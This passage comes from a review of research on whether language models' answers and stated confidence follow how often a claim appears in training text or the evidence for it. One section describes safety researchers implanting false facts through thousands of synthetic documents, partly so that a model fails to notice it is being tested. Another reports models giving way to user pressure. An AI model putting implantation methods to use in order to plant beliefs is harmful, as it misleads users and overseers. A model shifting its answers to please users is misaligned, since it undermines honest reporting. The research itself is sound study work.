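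The truth about a myth is often a denial, so negation is difficult to remove completely from these questions. A model could score well by learning to deny anything that sounds like folklore, without considering the evidence for each claim. Testing for this would require including surprising truths among the myths, such as the fact that bananas are slightly radioactive. A model that only recognised the style of folklore would tend to deny those too.

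Some labels are also open to dispute. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7%. They revised 43 questions and estimated that careful readers would dispute 2% to 6% of their judgements. In the comments on Turner and Kurzeja's post, *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one commenter complained that many questions were badly labelled. One of the benchmark's authors replied that the commenter had identified only one, but acknowledged that there were mistakes. These disputes are far too few to explain GPT-3's low scores, but they could account for a gap of a few points between two strong models.

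### Myths that people accept and models reject

In one comparison, four language models accepted fewer psychology myths than people did, which would be unexpected if models simply repeated popular beliefs. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked the models whether each of 50 statements from a 2009 book on myths in popular psychology was true or false. The statements included the claims that we use only 10% of our brains and that handwriting reveals personality. With neutral wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The human results used for comparison, from a study of psychology students, were 51% and 63%.

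These results count against the idea that models reproduce public opinion. They don't show that the models weighed the evidence, because a belief can be much more common among the public than in the training texts. People who believe that we use 10% of our brains rarely write articles about it, whereas writers who want to correct the belief often do. The statements also come from a book that refutes each of them, and other authors have repeated its corrections. A model that followed the majority of its training texts might therefore reject most of these statements.

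Another experiment in the study offers some support for this explanation. Koopman and Zuccon searched a general collection of web passages for each myth and gave the models the top result. This usually reduced acceptance of the myths. Llama 4's rate fell from 8% to zero, although Gemini's rose slightly to 10%. If the top passage tends to weaken a myth, corrections are probably common in pretraining text too. Koopman and Zuccon leave the cause open because developers rarely disclose their training data, and they suggest training a model on text with a controlled balance of support and refutation.

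All 50 statements count as false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would score zero for myth belief. Some of the statements are also debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people. Eight per cent is only four statements, so a few debatable ones could account for much of a model's apparent myth belief.

The models' answers were also easy to change. They accepted more myths when the user claimed to believe them and fewer when the user sounded sceptical. Koopman and Zuccon then had each model write a passage supporting each myth and gave the passage back to it as information. Acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but was only 4% for Llama 4. The models had written the passages themselves, so three of the four changed many answers without new evidence. The prompt told them to use the information provided, so some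 of this change may come from following that instruction.

### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

TruthfulQA and the myths study mostly record which answer a model chooses and give little information about how sure it is. Meyer and colleagues did collect stated confidence from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in the trivia test, where repeated samples sometimes all agreed on a wrong answer, such as a wrong origin for the ambulance. Stated confidence was a much better guide to correctness than agreement among samples. It scored more than 0.93 for both models, while agreement scored 0.765 and 0.790, where 0.5 is chance.

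Meyer and colleagues describe these repeated errors as shared misconceptions, but the samples all came from the same model. That the samples agree shows that the model makes the error consistently, which could happen because many texts contain the error or because the model learned one fact badly. Nobody compared the errors with the training text, so they are weak evidence that popularity causes confident mistakes.

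In a further test, DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 short biographical claims and stated its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 92% for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. Confidence was lower for the contradicted claims, but 83% would still give a reader little reason to suspect an error. Five claims are too few to estimate that average precisely.

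### Why known corrections matter

All these tests need an agreed answer, which is usually available to the models. Lin and colleagues took many of their corrections from Wikipedia, which models also learn from. Developers can also reward the corrected answer in post-training, as they may have done with questions like those in TruthfulQA. A model can therefore stop repeating a myth because it has learned the published correction, without assessing the evidence behind it.

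Contested questions, such as what quantum mechanics means, have no such correction for a model to learn or for developers to reward, so the progress since GPT-3 on questions about mirrors and knuckles may not extend to them. Meyer and colleagues excluded one contested question, about the origin of French fries, from their trivia set because its answer was in dispute.

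## Tracing answers and confidence back to the training text

TruthfulQA scores measure a model's answers, but not what its training text contained. Most large developers keep that text secret, but a few publish it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, releases the training text for its OLMo models, and the Pythia and BLOOM models also have public training corpora. With these models, researchers can count how often something appears in the text and compare the count with the model's answers and confidence.

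### Searching a training corpus

The simplest tool is an index of n-grams, which are runs of consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). An index called infini-gram sorts every position in a corpus by the text that follows it, so all copies of a phrase end up next to each other and are quick to count. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used infini-gram to count copies of sentences and explains that such counts are minimums because the search misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks. The OLMo-2 index also omits the separate text used in the last stage of those models' pretraining.

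Exact matching can't find paraphrased claims, so researchers often count how many texts mention two names together. Infini-gram can do this for names within 1,000 tokens of each other, although *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that the count is only an estimate for very frequent terms. Entity linking, a slower method, uses software to recognise that "Florence" and "City of Florence" are the same place.

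Influence scores estimate how strongly a training text pushed the network towards a given output, usually by comparing gradients, the adjustments that each text would make to the network. When a model's training data is secret, researchers have only substitutes, such as how many people view a subject's Wikipedia page.

### Topics and positions

Most of these counts measure how often a topic appears, not how often a position on it appears. A search for "Copenhagen interpretation" finds texts by physicists who reject it as well as by those who accept it. To estimate a position's share of the corpus, a person or a model has to read each text and record which position it supports.

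Researchers sometimes treat how often a claim's terms appear together as if it measured the evidence for the claim. *QuCo-RAG* (2025), a method for detecting likely errors, describes a claim as having "evidential support" if its two main names appear together even once in the training corpus, though it acknowledges that the names may appear together for unrelated reasons. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes a training reward based on how often a sentence's subject and object appear together in Wikipedia, ignoring the relation between them. The false sentence "Marie Curie was born in Paris" would probably earn a high reward, because many articles mention both Curie and Paris.

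A language model can give a wrong answer because that answer often appears with the subject in the training text. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words. They estimated that BERT was 18.5 percentage points more likely to choose a name if it was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the training text, rather than the second most often. Some of the sentences expressed a relation other than the one being tested, and BERT completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". The estimate assumes that they had measured every factor that affects both BERT's answers and how often the names appear with the subject, which they could not test.

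### Accuracy and the number of documents

In the best-known counting study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with ten such documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

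People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Without them, the model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so those documents were probably a cause of its earlier accuracy.

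These counts also measure how often a topic comes up in the training text. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had found, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. The other 40% mentioned both names but did not help answer the question.

Many later researchers have measured popularity without using the training text. Mallen and colleagues, who created the question set PopQA in 2023, used monthly Wikipedia page views and found that errors were more common on rare subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used the same measure with Llama 3 8B. Between the least and most viewed subjects, correct answers rose from 5% to 52%, but errors based on a real association with the subject also rose, from 1% to 14%.

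Popularity still affects newer models, but the effect varies. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested what models could state about subjects with few or many entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the known facts about the least popular group of subjects and 47% about the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both shares rose with popularity.

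### Popular answers and confidence

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a model is in its wrong answers. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average token probability of the answer. They had no access to the training text, so they counted Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

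About 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, as when a model names a better-known director. A model may also give a name strongly connected to the subject, such as the film's producer. Wrong answers that appeared with the subject more often tended to get higher confidence. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. It was weaker for the other five models, between 0.14 and 0.46. For basketball players it was close to zero, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and a birthplace.

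For films and songs, the relationship was no weaker in larger models of the same family. This is some of the most direct evidence that confidence follows frequency even when the answer is wrong. But it comes from older models and is based on token probability, not stated confidence.

### Counting positions on political questions

Two studies have gone further and classified the position each text takes. In the first, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on topics such as abortion and the death penalty. They searched five public corpora for keywords from each case and had a language model rate each text from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour). They compared these ratings with models' answers and with a survey of the public.

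Most of the models tested showed no significant correlation with surveyed opinion, so they did not simply reproduce what the public thinks. The views of two OLMo models did correlate with those in Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, at 0.63 and 0.57. The views of GPT-4o and other models also correlated with Dolma, although there was no evidence that they had been trained on that exact corpus. The main public corpora lean the same way, so a correlation with one of them does not show that a model learned its views there.

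Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, took random samples of documents instead of searching for keywords. On eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment, they counted the documents that supported a policy (*S*) and those that opposed it (*O*), and calculated

(*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*).

This score is the corpus share on a different scale. If 80 documents support a policy and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.6 and the corpus share is 80%. The researchers measured each model's position by giving it 239 political statements in 72 wordings, 30 times each, and recording how consistently it agreed. This consistency is a form of confidence, though not stated confidence.

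The average correlation between models and their training data was 0.88. OLMo 3 already had a correlation of 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus before post-training, which suggests that its political lean did not begin in post-training. But each correlation is based on only eight issues, and Pythia's, 0.66, was not statistically significant. A model that exaggerated every lean by the same factor would also have the same correlation, so a high correlation doesn't mean that 80% support in the text produces 80% agreement in the answers.

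Ceron and colleagues chose models whose corpora did not overlap, but the corpora's positions still correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. Any of these models would therefore have matched another model's corpus nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not claim that changing the training text would change the models' positions proportionally.

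### Tracing a stated confidence figure

Xia and colleagues trace stated confidence with a method they call TracVC. The model first answers a question, then gives the probability that its answer is correct. A search engine finds the ten training texts that share the most words with the question and answer, and the ten that share the most words with the request for confidence and the figure given. For a question about the escape from Alcatraz, the first ten might be about the escape and the second ten about confidence or probability in general. TracVC searches pretraining and post-training text separately.

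It then gives each retrieved text *d* an influence score relative to the test exchange *x*, which consists of the question, answer, request and figure:

influence = (∇ℓ(*d*) · ∇ℓ(*x*)) / (‖∇ℓ(*d*)‖ ‖∇ℓ(*x*)‖).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers giving how much the loss on a text would change with a small change in each parameter. The formula is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. It is near 1 if training on *d* would adjust the network in the direction that makes *x* more likely, 0 if the two adjustments are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. Xia and colleagues used only the gradient for the network's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token.

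For each question, Xia and colleagues compared every text about the content with every text about confidence, which gives 100 pairs for each training stage. The final ratio is the number of pairs in which the content text scored higher, divided by the number in which the confidence text did. They calculated it over 4,817 questions from five sets, including TruthfulQA and PopQA.

| Model | Pretraining text | Post-training text | Both |
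|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 |

A ratio of 0.78 means that the content text had more influence in about 44% of the pairs, and 1.42 means about 59%. Texts that only contained the language of confidence influenced OLMo2-13B more often than texts about the question did, so of the models, it best fits the idea that stated confidence is a way of speaking. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also reports behaviour that fits this idea. When asked for a percentage, assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

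But Xia and colleagues warn that individual influence scores are noisy and sometimes predict poorly what would happen if developers retrained the model without a text, so they used a ratio over many pairs. For OLMo2-13B, the average scores suggest the opposite of the ratio, since they were higher for content texts.

The choice of corpus is another problem. Xia and colleagues searched an index of Dolma v1.7 for all three models, but *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* lists a different pretraining corpus, OLMo-mix-1124, for the two OLMo-2 models. Some of the pretraining texts that TracVC found may therefore not have been in those models' training data.

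The ratios also hardly changed when Xia and colleagues left the confidence figure out of the test exchange. For OLMo2-13B, the ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.75. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the scores mostly measure influence on the question, the answer and the wording of the request, rather than on the confidence figure the method is supposed to explain.

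A ratio above 1 does not show that a model weighs evidence. The search matches words, so a content text may support the answer, contradict it or only mention the subject. OLMo2-7B's ratio of 1.42 is evidence that its confidence is not purely a manner of speaking, but it does not indicate whether that confidence follows popularity or evidence.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence may also reflect how likely a model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and chose whether to send it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". It was told about this choice only after it had stated its confidence.

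Kumaran measured how well confidence predicted the later choice and the answer's correctness, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

The gap of 0.16 is weak evidence on its own. If a model sends every answer in which it has more than 70% confidence, its confidence will predict its choices perfectly, even if that confidence is a genuine estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. If the remainder had contained extra information about the truth, it should have predicted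 both.

The gap also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark. The second test is less informative for these models because the probability of a final answer captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

These results seem to conflict with those of Meyer and colleagues, whose models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with scores above 0.93. The highest such score in Kumaran's main comparison was 0.77. Most of Kumaran's benchmarks were much harder than Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, which may explain much of the difference.

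Kumaran's study supports the "neither" hypothesis, since part of stated confidence seems to follow something other than correctness. But the study did not examine training text, so popularity could still affect stated confidence indirectly if models are more likely to stand by answers that appear there often.

### Text that a government produced in volume

In most corpora, popularity and evidence are hard to separate because nobody controlled how often each claim was repeated. State propaganda is an exception. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines Chinese news articles that the government either scripted and told newspapers to publish or selected for an official app.

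They compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus of web pages. More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with the state material, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the material reached the corpus through other sites.

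These copies are dependent sources, and newspapers that must print a script whether or not it is true add no evidence for it. A count of documents would still show a large majority for the script's view. Censorship can raise that view's share of the corpus further by removing text that disagrees. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian text for this reason, on certain topics where they judged that one view dominated because the law suppressed the alternatives.

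Waight and colleagues tested the effect on answers by giving an open model, Llama 2 13B, additional pretraining on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country.

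Waight and colleagues also trained the model on the same number of other state-controlled articles about similar events, and separately on the same number of ordinary Chinese web pages. Both made the model more favourable, but less so than the scripted articles did, so volume was not the only cause. The researchers suggest that models learn a message more easily when its wording is consistent.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly in that country, commercial models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues report that the main results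 for commercial models also held for the newest models available when the study was published.

They acknowledge that the comparison between countries is correlational, and that their experiment may not resemble the training of commercial models. They also measured how favourable the answers were, not how confident the models were in them. Even so, the results show that text can change a model's answers even when the amount of it is little evidence that it is true. The problem may extend well beyond China, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and identifies state media in pretraining corpora.

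### Why a correlation with frequency is not enough

Outside such cases, well-supported claims are usually repeated more than poorly supported ones, so a model whose confidence depended entirely on evidence would still be more confident in answers that appeared more often. In Ni and colleagues' film questions, GPT-3.5's correct answers appeared with the film in a median of nine Wikipedia articles, compared with two for its wrong answers. A rule that used only the number of shared articles sorted right film answers from wrong ones 88% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the models' own token probabilities.

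Looking only at wrong answers, as Ni and colleagues also did, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some wrong answers are better guesses than others. A film's producer is a more reasonable guess for its director than a random name, since some people do both jobs. Higher confidence in the producer could reflect that as well as how often the two names appear together.

Even deleting text does not separate the two explanations. For the questions they selected, Kandpal and colleagues removed every document they had found that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which removed both the repetition and the information. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to change the number of copies while keeping the information in them the same.

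## Experiments that control how often a claim appears in training

Researchers who write the training text themselves can choose how often each claim appears in it. They can also choose whether the false claims agree with one another, how plausible they are and which sources make them.

### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems

For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one, so half the solutions in the corpus are correct.

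The incorrect solutions contain either random or coherent errors. Random errors, which resemble slips by many different people, change a step arbitrarily and are unrelated from one problem to the next. Coherent errors, which resemble a shared misconception, apply the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, to every problem of the same type. For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15, but a random error might give 2*x* + 11, and the false rule gives 2*x* + 5.

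The usual test of which solution a model favours compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one incorrect answer, which can mislead when several wrong answers are possible. Suppose a problem has four possible wrong answers, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are correct but cannot predict which error will appear. If it matches these frequencies, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. The correct answer is therefore four times as probable as any single wrong answer, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable as the correct one.

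Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(false)).

In the example, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. A model that had memorised the one error in its training text and gave the other three no probability would also score 0.5. A score above 0.5 therefore means the correct answer gets more probability than its frequency explains.

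This measure overturned some of Krestnikov's conclusions. In an earlier version, Krestnikov argued that models filter out errors more strongly when the errors come from several false rules, because a mixture of rules is harder to compress. The smallest model ranked the correct solution first in 47% of comparisons with one false rule and 79% with two. But the share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so the apparent improvement came from dividing the same probability among more wrong answers. In the current version, Krestnikov withdraws the argument and treats compression only as the idea that motivated the experiments.

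| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer wins the comparison | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer when the errors were random, nine points more than frequency matching would give. The share was 59.4% with a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution. Small models also assign probability to answers that never appeared in their training text, so their low shares for the correct answer don't mean that they favoured errors. In a related test with no false solutions, the share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

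When the errors were coherent, models of every size gave the correct answers no more probability than the false ones. The correct answers' shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. A similar test replaced names consistently in Wikipedia text, for example changing every "France" to "Japan", and the models did not favour the original paragraphs either. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. With that rule, the correct answer had a share of 55.6% in the largest model, which Krestnikov could not explain.

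Nothing in the main corpus exposed the false rule as wrong, so a perfect reasoner with no other information would also have been undecided. The coherent result therefore does not show a failure to weigh evidence. In a variant of the experiment, the problems included steps that checked results across different branches of mathematics. The largest model then ranked the correct solution first in 60.5% of comparisons, compared with 51.4% without the checks. This suggests that evidence within the text can count against a coherent error, but Krestnikov measured this effect only with the two-way comparison.

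### Errors that follow a pattern

Krestnikov also tested whether models filter errors less when they can predict them. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, and each problem had an average of about 17.5 possible wrong answers. Krestnikov counted all of these in every condition and changed only the method for choosing which one appeared in the training text.

When the choice was random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. In the "learnable" condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the size of the error, and the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. Another formula, equally fixed, used all the numbers in the problem, but the models did not learn it and the share stayed above 50%. A fixed rule for the errors therefore pushed the correct answer's share below 50% only when the models could learn the rule.

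At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer selected by the pattern, so the models did not necessarily come to favour the false answers. The share could have fallen because the models became less sure of the correct answer, but the saved results are not enough to tell. The two conditions also used different problems, which may have differed in difficulty.

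### When errors outnumber correct answers

Krestnikov also gave each problem two or four random errors for every correct solution. These results include some problems that the main test left out, so the share for one error is slightly below 59.0%.

| Errors per correct solution | Share expected from frequency | Measured share (86 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
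| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

Frequency mattered, since the correct answer lost probability as errors became more common. But the correct answer kept a higher probability than its frequency alone would predict, and this advantage did not shrink. With four errors per correct solution, the wrong answers had 63.9% of the probability in total, split among them. A model that always gives its most likely answer could therefore be right even when most of its training text is wrong, provided that the errors are spread across different answers.

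Coherent errors do not divide their probability in this way, because each problem has only one false answer, so splitting cannot distort the comparison. The smallest model ranked the false solution first in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. This is the study's clearest evidence for the popularity hypothesis, since the model usually ranked the more common of two consistent answers first when nothing else in the text could decide between them.

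### Changing facts that a model has already learned

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on the contradictory solutions. Developers also update existing models by training them on new text, which is called continued pretraining. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how repeated false statements affect models at this stage. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 52 subjects from areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and chemistry.

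The researchers paired each correct answer with a plausible false one, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal, or 78 instead of 79 as the atomic number of gold. The new training text consisted only of passages about these facts, written in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, academic articles, forums and social media. Of these passages, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% contained the false answer.

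Churina and colleagues measured what they call belief by comparing the token probabilities of the two answers:

log *P*(correct answer | question) − log *P*(false answer | question).

If a model gives the correct answer, "cheetah", a probability of 0.6 and the false answer, "tiger", a probability of 0.06, the difference between their natural log probabilities is about 2.3. The difference is zero when the two answers are equally likely and negative when the false one is more likely. The researchers also recorded whether the answers the models wrote were correct, false or neither.

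When 10% of the new text was false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. This rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and to over 55% when at least 90% was false, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, which doesn't match the detailed results at 50%.) Roughly 25–35% of answers were unclear throughout, so false text mainly replaced correct answers with false ones rather than making the models undecided.

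Models often kept the correct answer through a long stretch of training and then switched abruptly. With entirely false text, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 training steps. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised facts or facts tied to a particular time. This is surprising if repetition during the original pretraining protects a fact, but Churina and colleagues did not count how often each fact had appeared there.

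The results depend on frequency, but the 10% condition is much heavier exposure than a 10% share of text from the open web would be, because the training text covered little else. The training also sharply lowered scores on a test of common sense, by much more than continued pretraining without false statements did. At first, some models could justify their new answers, for example by explaining that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons. Later in training, the false answers remained but the explanations often became repetitive or incoherent. Some of the changes may therefore reflect general damage to the model rather than the learning of a different fact.

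### Implanting a false fact with thousands of documents

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to accept a false fact, for example to keep it from detecting a test. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues studied how thoroughly this can work. For each of 24 false facts, they used a language model to generate 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, from a description of a world where the fact was true. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

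The 40,000 documents are an extreme case of dependent sources. They all derive from one description, so together they provide no more evidence than that description does. The model usually adopted the false fact anyway, as the popularity hypothesis predicts. But the documents gave no sign of their common origin, and a person who read thousands of apparently separate textbooks and news reports might also have been convinced. The experiment therefore shows that hidden dependence can mislead models, but it does not show that they would ignore dependence they could see.

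Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Models typically began to answer according to the false fact at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible facts needed more. They also tested using fewer distinct documents and repeating each one more often, with the total amount of training unchanged. For the more plausible facts, repetition worked about as well as new documents. For one implausible fact, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

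Making the documents more diverse hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model use the false fact much more in related tasks. For example, a model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might use the higher figure in code for a smart oven. Repetition alone can therefore change a model's answer to a direct question without changing its behavior in every related task.

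### Plausible falsehoods are easier to implant

The 24 facts ranged from easy to very hard to accept:

| Type of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| An event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
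| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The documents worked well for most of these but were less reliable for obvious falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues also measured plausibility directly, using the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. The original model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well. The ratings therefore missed some of the information in the token probabilities about how firmly the model held a fact.

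A model could find a claim implausible because it conflicts with many well-supported facts or because the training text repeatedly contradicts it. Both reasons apply to a claim that contradicts gravity's inverse square law. These experiments show that what a model has already learned limits the effect of new repetition, but they do not show whether that limit comes from the evidence or from earlier repetition.

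### Whether implanted facts survive reasoning and challenge

The model usually kept giving the false answer when challenged, which suggests that the documents had taught it more than to repeat a sentence. Slocum and colleagues told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, but this lowered the rate of false answers only slightly. In four-turn debates, another model pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth, but the trained model usually kept its position on all but the most implausible facts. By contrast, a model that had only been given the false fact in its prompt often gave it up.

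More reasoning did not help much either. In a test with six false facts, Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before it answered. None of the four ways they tried to lengthen the reasoning consistently reduced the false answers. The model reasoned from the implanted claim and seldom rejected it. In one case it mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose the implanted 450°F. Newer, more capable reasoning models may find such contradictions more easily.

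The obvious falsehoods were less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the network's internal activity. These classifiers usually labeled implanted claims as true, except for the most obvious falsehoods. A stricter classifier could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. It may have picked up on the style of the synthetic documents, so this result does not prove that the model internally represented the claims as false.

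Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on many facts, each placed in a labelled space at the start of the prompt and followed by a document that assumed it was true. They then put new false facts in the same space and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

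The number of documents per fact mattered less. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the rate was 21% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. None of these figures measures how often a model must see a claim to accept it, because the facts tested had never appeared in training. The model had learned that whatever appeared in the labelled space would agree with the text after it, which is close to learning that a source is reliable.

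Acceptance learned this way was also easier to undo. When a user twice objected that authoritative sources contradicted the claim, these models stuck to it less often than models trained on 10,000 documents about that one fact. Obvious falsehoods were again among the claims that models stuck to least often.

### Learning which sources to trust

If models can learn which sources are more reliable, how often a claim appears might matter less than its source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using invented names for famous people. For example, the training data might include a statement that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra and separate questions and answers showing that xyz was a queen. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which stood for its source. One source's statements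 always matched the questions and answers, while the other's always contradicted them.

In a second stage, they trained the model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, on new statements from both sources, this time without questions and answers. The model then answered questions about the new names better when the statement had come from the reliable source. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was greater in larger models.

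Krasheninnikov and colleagues also made the sources less predictable. When each source was right half the time, the source made no difference, and the model absorbed statements more when they fitted the questions and answers. When one source was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the source mattered more than the fit. The model absorbed the reliable source's occasional false statements more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones. The training text contained answers that contradicted those false statements. Without such answers, relying on the better source would be sensible.

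One result complicates the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable source. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced a third source that the model had never seen, the model was better at naming the people in the new source's statements than those in the reliable source's statements. They could not explain this. When they trained on everything in a single stage instead, the model did better with the reliable source than with the new one.

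"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training text, since the model had no other way to check. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings or conspiracy theories could therefore make a bad source look reliable, if enough other text agrees with it. So even when a model judges claims by their source, how often a claim appears in training can still affect the result.

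### Groups of truthful writers

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models learn about groups of sources as well as individual ones. Writers who are accurate about one subject tend to be accurate about others, and may share features such as a formal style. A model could learn this group as a "persona" and use it to predict what an accurate writer would say about a new subject.

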